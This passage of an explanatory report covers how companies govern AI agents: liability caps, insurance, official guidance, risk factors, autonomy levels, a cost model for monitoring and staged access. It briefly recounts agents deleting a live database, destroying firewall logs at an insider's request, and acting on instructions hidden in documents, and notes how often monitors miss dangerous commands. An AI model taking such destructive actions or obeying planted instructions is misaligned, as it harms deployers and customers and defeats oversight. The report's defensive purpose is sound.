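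This division is broadly reasonable, because the company knows what its task requires and the supplier doesn't. It also suits OpenAI, a supplier with an interest in placing responsibility for outcomes with its customers. Responsibility is harder to assign for some failures, such as when an agent with reasonable permissions ignores a plain instruction, because the company chose the permissions but the supplier trained the model.

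Contracts settle such cases between the parties, often through an *indemnity* (a promise to cover the other side's losses) and a cap on what either side can owe. Suppose an agent's mistake costs a company's customers $500,000. The supplier accepts that its model was at fault, but the contract caps its liability at a year's fees, or $60,000. The company can recover only that amount and must cover the other $440,000 itself.

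The cap doesn't bind the customers, who never signed the contract. They can sue the company for the full amount, and perhaps the supplier as well. AB 316 applies to both those who develop AI and those who use it, and lets each present evidence of the other's fault. The law firm Baker Botts advises companies to vet their suppliers, keep records of how they deploy AI, and allocate responsibility clearly in their contracts. A company that can't show what its agent did will struggle to prove that the supplier was at fault, so a deployer whose supplier holds the logs should secure a right to them in the contract.

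### Insurance

Insurance could cover the remaining $440,000, but companies can't be sure it will. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reported in July that insurers, along with courts and regulators, were leaving businesses to pay for their chatbots' errors. Coverage for agents' errors is less clear and may depend largely on how a policy defines the event it covers.

The theft at Binance was an attack by outsiders, which is what people generally buy cyber insurance for. At PocketOS, the company's own agent made the deletion without any break-in, so a policy limited to unauthorised access might not cover it. The subscription renewal is even less like an attack, because the system worked as designed and the loss is a contract the company didn't want.

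A deployer can ask its insurer for written answers on these three cases before giving an agent access to money or customer data. The insurer may ask what limits apply to the agent, who can stop it and how long the company keeps its logs. A company that leaves its agents unsupervised would have trouble answering these questions.

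## Which agents should be banned, monitored or left to run?

A company can set different policies for different agents, and even for different tasks done by the same agent. Dayos, which sells office automation software, gave the agent on its own IT help desk different amounts of freedom for different requests. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide to good practice from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the case.

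Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Resolve the request once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 30% | Diagnosing failed connections between systems | Find the cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
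| 10% | Releasing software, changing security settings or permissions | Nothing |

Dayos says the agent replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. It gives no error rates, and it sells the platform the agent runs on.

Most of this sorting looks sensible, but password resets may not belong in the safest group. An engineer can reverse a reset. But if the agent resets a password for the wrong person, that person may read somebody else's mailbox within minutes, and an audit days later can't undo that. A company should ask whether it can reverse an action's effects, which is harder than reversing the action itself.

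### What official bodies and OpenAI recommend

The strictest advice comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts. In May 2026 they advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They recommended starting with clearly defined tasks, widening an agent's access and independence in stages, and reducing both after failures. They also suggested asking whether a simpler program could do the job and whether the process is worth keeping. Until standards mature, the agencies would put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

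OpenAI sets no such ceiling. In its guide, it advises companies to start with a narrow purpose and limited access, and says they can consider allowing more once they have evidence that the limits work. It also warns that controls which get in the way of legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools.

IMDA doesn't set a general limit either. It asks each organisation to weigh a task's risks against its benefits, restrict what the agent can do, and decide whether it can tolerate the remaining risk. But it advises against using OpenClaw as supplied for critical systems, sensitive data or financial transactions.

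NIST, the American standards agency, is still working on its advice. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (February 2026) aims to produce voluntary guidelines, shared protocols and research on how agents prove their identity. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* that respondents to a government consultation widely agreed that security concerns were holding back adoption. The respondents thought established security principles still applied but needed adapting, and some wanted practical guidance on how to do this.

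Other NIST work covers narrower topics. NIST has proposed tailored sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, continues a NIST series on agents' identity and permissions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2026), a draft open for comment until 18 December, classifies attacks on agents and ways to reduce them. (NIST now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI.) *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026) lists the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as future work. A deployer can use these documents to secure an agent, but they offer little help yet with deciding which tasks to give it.

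The cyber agencies, OpenAI and IMDA all want narrow access for agents, a record of what agents do, and a person's approval before actions that are serious or hard to reverse. They also prefer limits that the agent can't override, rather than written instructions. The cyber agencies add that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary.

Their clearest conflict is over sensitive data. One of IMDA's model cases is Bank of Singapore, where agents read a customer's tax submissions and dividend statements and draft a memo on the source of the customer's wealth. The agents can't start work by themselves or decide anything, and a person checks the result. This task is hard to call non-sensitive, so the cyber agencies' advice seems to rule it out.

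The disagreement over risk may be smaller than it looks. An agent that can only prepare payments for approval is much less dangerous than one that can pay any invoice. If "low-risk" describes an agent after its limits apply, the cyber agencies could accept many of the uses that OpenAI and IMDA have in mind. "Non-sensitive" is harder to interpret this way, because the bank's agents read the tax records even if the bank tightly limits what they do next.

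The cyber agencies and IMDA also differ over routine work. The cyber agencies recommend real-time monitoring of agents' behaviour, including their internal processes. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale, and presents Dayos's periodic audits as a good example. Software could do much of the monitoring the cyber agencies want, so a company can partly satisfy both by paying for it.

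Each body's position fits its job. Security agencies deal with breaches but don't lose the work that restricted agents could have done. OpenAI sells agents, and IMDA wants Singapore's companies to adopt them with confidence. The cyber agencies' limit is a reasonable default for an organisation that can't yet list or stop its agents. If an organisation has tested the restrictions it places on its agents, a blanket rule against sensitive data probably rules out too much useful work.

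### Factors for sorting tasks

*Reversibility* differs even between ordinary office tasks. In an example from IMDA, an agent that books a meeting on the wrong day can move it, but it can't take back an email sent to outsiders. Contracts and sales are hard to reverse because other people start to rely on them. A company can sometimes make an action reversible by adding a delay, as Railway did when it extended its 48-hour undo period to deletions requested by programs.

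Alongside *blast radius*, OpenAI uses the *maximum completed effect*, the most serious outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else must make a decision. Suppose a customer-service agent can refund up to 100 customers a day, at most $50 each, and a manager must review each day's total before approving refunds for the next day. The agent's maximum completed effect is $5,000.

Permissions can be more dangerous in combination, as with the feedback agent that could both read customer records and send email. An update can also add a danger, for instance by letting a connection write data it could previously only read. OpenAI advises keeping such new abilities switched off until somebody reviews them.

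If an agent will deal with other organisations' agents, Reid and colleagues advise deployers to work out who governs those agents before deciding whether to deploy, because deployers may not be able to apply some of the necessary controls themselves.

*Exposure to untrusted content* depends on who can write what the agent reads. An internal handbook that a few colleagues maintain is fairly safe, but an invoice is riskier because anyone can send one. IMDA suggests *taint tracing*, which means tracking how outside material can move through a system. The danger depends on what the agent can do with that material. An instruction hidden in a document can do little harm if the agent can only show a summary to one person, but it is serious if the agent can also send files.

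*Time to harm* matters relative to time to detection. Flawed code often fails a test within minutes, but a flawed legal document may look fine until a qualified lawyer reads it. Reid and colleagues give this difference as one reason agents do better in software than in law.

Some harm can be seen only across many decisions. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) describes lending systems that lower an applicant's score when they are less certain about it. Suppose two equally creditworthy people both have an estimated score of 700. The system subtracts 10 points from the one with a long credit history and 40 from the one with a short history, so their adjusted scores are 690 and 660. If the pass mark is 680, only the first gets a loan. A check that people with equal adjusted scores are treated equally will pass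 every decision, even though people with short histories are refused more often. The three researchers, who work at the bank Santander's AI laboratory, demonstrate the problem in simulations, not with real loans. To catch it, a lender would have to compare approval rates across groups often enough to act before many people had been refused.

*Legal duties* can settle the matter before the other factors are considered. For example, once the EU's rules for high-risk systems apply, an agent that screens job applicants will need a human overseer however well it performs. A gap in the rules doesn't remove responsibility. Joshi and colleagues point out that American bank regulators left agents out of their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk, but still hold each bank responsible for governing them.

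These factors shouldn't be averaged, because an agent could score well on four of them and still be able to delete the customer database, like the agent at PocketOS. An agent is a good candidate to run unsupervised only if no factor raises a serious problem. An action is a good candidate for a ban if it could do large, permanent harm before any check could stop it, and the company can't cap that harm. Most other work needs some monitoring.

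### A ladder of autonomy

A deployer that chooses monitored operation must also decide how involved a person will be. IMDA describes four levels of involvement, adapted from work at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. The right-hand column shows each level for an invoice agent.

| Level | The person's part | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | A clerk approves each lookup, entry and payment |
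| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, and can take over at any time | A clerk approves each payment and can correct an entry midway |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or deals with failures | A clerk approves payments above $1,000 |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing in advance, but may audit the work later | A clerk reads a sample of the log each week |

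The lowest level may not be the safest, because it produces the most prompts and people stop reading prompts carefully when there are many. At the highest level, an agent runs unsupervised if nobody does the audit and no software checks its actions.

IMDA treats autonomy and *action-space*, meaning what an agent can do, as separate choices. One coding agent might decide for itself which files to read but be unable to change them. Another might be able to change files and browse the web but need approval at each step. The first has more autonomy, but the second can do far more damage if a tired reviewer approves everything.

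Companies can also review more autonomous agents more thoroughly before deployment. The drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of autonomy. Agents at the lower levels go through a quick review, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at the top may need testing and a review of how they fit into the company's systems. MSD is also building a system to enforce its rules automatically, which it wants in place before it allows the higher levels.

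### A simple cost model

The factors help to sort clear cases. For others, a rough calculation can show whether monitoring is worth its cost. Suppose agents carry out *N* actions, each worth *v*. Each action has a probability *p* of being harmful, and each harmful action costs *L*. Monitoring prevents a share *c* of the harm but wrongly blocks a share *f* of actions, and each wrongly blocked action costs *d*. Staff and software add a fixed cost, *m*.

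| Policy | Net value |
|---|---|
| Unsupervised operation | *N*(*v* − *pL*) |
| Monitored operation | *N*(*v* − *p*(1 − *c*)*L* − *fd*) − *m* |
| A ban that everyone obeys | 0 |

In an illustrative case, agents take 10,000 actions worth $2 each, and one in 10,000 is harmful. Monitoring has a fixed cost of $4,000, prevents 80% of the harm and wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, at a cost of $5 per wrongly blocked action. The 80% and 0.4% are close to Anthropic's March results for auto mode, but the other figures are invented.

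One harmful action occurs on average, so unsupervised operation yields $20,000 − *L*. Monitoring costs $4,200 in all and leaves a fifth of the harm, so it yields $15,800 − 0.2*L*.

| Loss from a harmful action | Unsupervised | Monitored | Ban | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $19,000 | $15,600 | $0 | Unsupervised |
| $20,000 | $0 | $11,800 | $0 | Monitored |
| $500,000 | −$480,000 | −$84,200 | $0 | Ban |

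Unsupervised operation and monitoring are equally good at a loss of $5,250. Monitoring is best from there up to $79,000, and a ban is best above that.

Even for medium-sized losses, monitoring can be the best policy only if *c* is greater than (*Nfd* + *m*)/(*Nv*). This means it must prevent a larger share of the harm than the share of the agents' value it uses up. Here it costs $4,200 of the agents' $20,000 value, so it must prevent more than 21% of the harm. A good automated check with clear instructions should do that easily, but a reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, would not.

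The thresholds move a lot when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Unsupervised is best below | A ban is best above |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,250 | $79,000 |
| Three actions in 10,000 are harmful | $1,750 | $26,300 |
| Monitoring prevents only 30% of harm | $14,000 | $22,600 |
| 100,000 actions | $750 | $97,000 |
| 1,000 actions | $20,000 | $20,000 |

In the last row, monitoring is never worthwhile because its fixed cost is twice the value of the work. A small firm may therefore do better with checks built into a product than with its own monitoring system.

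Companies know less about *p* than about any other input. By the 3/*n* rule given earlier, even 10,000 actions without harm are compatible with a true rate of three in 10,000, which would cut both thresholds to a third. A company that is unsure of *p* should repeat the calculation with several values and check whether its choice changes.

The model also uses averages, which can hide a ruinous loss. At a loss of $60,000 per harmful action, monitored operation still has an expected value of $3,800. But there is about an 18% chance that at least one harmful action gets through, leaving the firm at least $44,200 down. A large bank could take that risk many times, but a firm with $40,000 in reserve should refuse it because the loss would exceed its reserve.

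A ban that some staff ignore is worth less than zero when the possible loss is large. If hidden agents still carry out a tenth of the actions, and each of those is three times as likely to be harmful, the ban yields $2,000 − 0.3*L*, which is worse than monitoring at every level of loss. If hidden actions are no more dangerous than others, the ban becomes the best policy, but only when the possible loss is above $138,000. Both results assume that nobody uses hidden agents when the company offers monitored ones, which favours monitoring. They also assume that hidden agents can cause the same loss as monitored ones. If the company has locked unapproved agents out of its live database, staff who ignore the ban don't put the database at risk.

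The biggest omission is that a company can often reduce *L*. If $2,000 of engineering work capped a $60,000 loss at $3,000, letting the agent run unsupervised would yield $15,000, compared with $3,800 for monitoring it without the cap. It therefore makes sense to narrow an agent's access before choosing a policy.

### Widening access in stages

An agent's access tends to grow after the company has chosen whether to ban it, monitor it or let it run. Suppose a mistake would cost $4,000, and the company reasonably leaves the agent unsupervised. Six months later, somebody connects the agent to the customer records, and a mistake could now cost $40,000. With the other inputs unchanged, running the agent unsupervised goes from a gain of $16,000 to a loss of $20,000, while monitoring it would still yield a gain of $7,800.

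Joshi and colleagues use the term *authority creep* for what happens when a financial firm introduces an agent to advise people, then drops one confirmation after another until the agent acts alone under rules written for a cautious trial. According to a description they quote, no one ever actually decides to give the agent that authority.

OpenAI's remedy is an *expansion gate*. Before an agent gets more access, the company writes down how the agent could fail or be misused, what could influence its decisions and which sensitive actions need approval. Somebody must then approve the additional authority. OpenAI also prefers permissions with a time limit, which seems a particularly good idea because a forgotten permission then expires instead of staying open.

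A clean record takes a long time to become good evidence that an agent can be left to run. To be reasonably confident that fewer than one action in 10,000 is harmful, a company needs about 30,000 actions without harm. An agent that performs 200 a day would take five months to reach that number, and a new model or tool would make much of the record out of date. A clean record on easy tasks also proves little about how the agent will handle harder ones.

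OpenAI's criterion is whether the limits work, and a company can test that much faster. In one afternoon, it can try 100 times to make the agent pay an unapproved supplier and check whether the payment system refuses every time. IMDA likewise recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment. Such tests show whether a known kind of harm would go through, but not how often the agent would try something harmful.

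An agent's permissions should be easier to restrict than to expand. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends rules that restrict them automatically when the agent behaves unexpectedly. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a design in which an agent's authority can expand while it complies and contract when it doesn't. They accept that automatic restriction will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and want companies to measure how often. Those interruptions are usually acceptable when an action could do lasting harm, since a person can restore access after investigating.

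After an incident, organisations are under pressure to get the agent working again. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, advises them to verify and strengthen containment first. The advice is voluntary and mainly for those who train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies say it may also apply to deployers.

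### Three agents

The table applies the factors to an agent that summarises documents for staff, one that processes invoices, and one that changes live systems.

| Factor | Document summariser | Invoice agent | Agent that changes live systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Easy, unless somebody has acted on a bad summary | Easy until the money leaves | Depends on backups and undo periods |
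| Blast radius | A misled reader, if the agent can't send or change anything | Payments up to the enforced limit | Possibly every customer |
| Untrusted content | Documents from outside | Every invoice | Error messages, other people's code |
| Time to harm | Until somebody relies on the summary | Days, if payments wait for a scheduled run | Seconds |
| Legal duties | Data protection, if documents contain personal data | Contracts, tax and accounting records | Contracts with customers, and rules for sectors such as health |
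| Policy | Unsupervised, within tight limits | Monitored, with some actions barred | Monitored for diagnosis; approval for changes; no deletions |

The summariser can run unsupervised as long as it reads only the documents its user chooses and shows the result only to that user. If each serious mistake costs $1,000, monitoring would cost more than it saves in the example above. The cyber agencies would still want logs, which are cheap to keep, even if nobody reads them routinely. If the company later lets the agent email its summaries or search the web, a hidden instruction in a document could cause a leak, so the agent should go through the gate again. Summaries of medical or disciplinary records need more care from the start, because a mistake could affect somebody's treatment or job.

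The invoice agent should run with monitoring. It can match routine invoices with purchase orders and queue the payments without asking anyone. The payment system should limit each payment and the daily total, and hold payments for a scheduled run so that people have time to find mistakes. A person should approve new suppliers and changed bank details after checking them with the supplier through a known contact. The agent should have no authority to make new commitments, so somebody in finance should handle a lapsing subscription. If the possible loss is $20,000, about what the company lost in the earlier example of the outdated bank account, monitored operation yields $11,800 and unsupervised operation yields nothing.

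The third agent can take the widest range of actions, so a single policy suits it badly. It can safely read error logs and work out why a service is failing, provided the logs contain no passwords or customer data. It can also propose a repair and test it on a copy of the system. An engineer should approve each change to the live system, based on a plain-language description of its effect. The agent's credentials should not allow it to delete databases or backups.

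These distinctions matter even for routine maintenance. In a scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a company gives an agent wide permission to change files so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider who isn't on the IT team asks it to install an update and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, destroying records that investigators might need. The Centre recommends that a person review any request to delete logs before the agent acts on it. Limiting the agent to the files that updates need to change would also have protected the logs.

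If a mistake on the live system could cost $500,000, a ban is better under the model than either monitoring the agent or leaving it to run. If tested backups and a delay before deletions take effect reduced the worst likely loss to $30,000, monitored operation would yield $9,800, before the cost of the backups. Dayos still bars its agent from making such changes to the live system, and plans to reconsider for specific actions once it has seen better safeguards work in practice.
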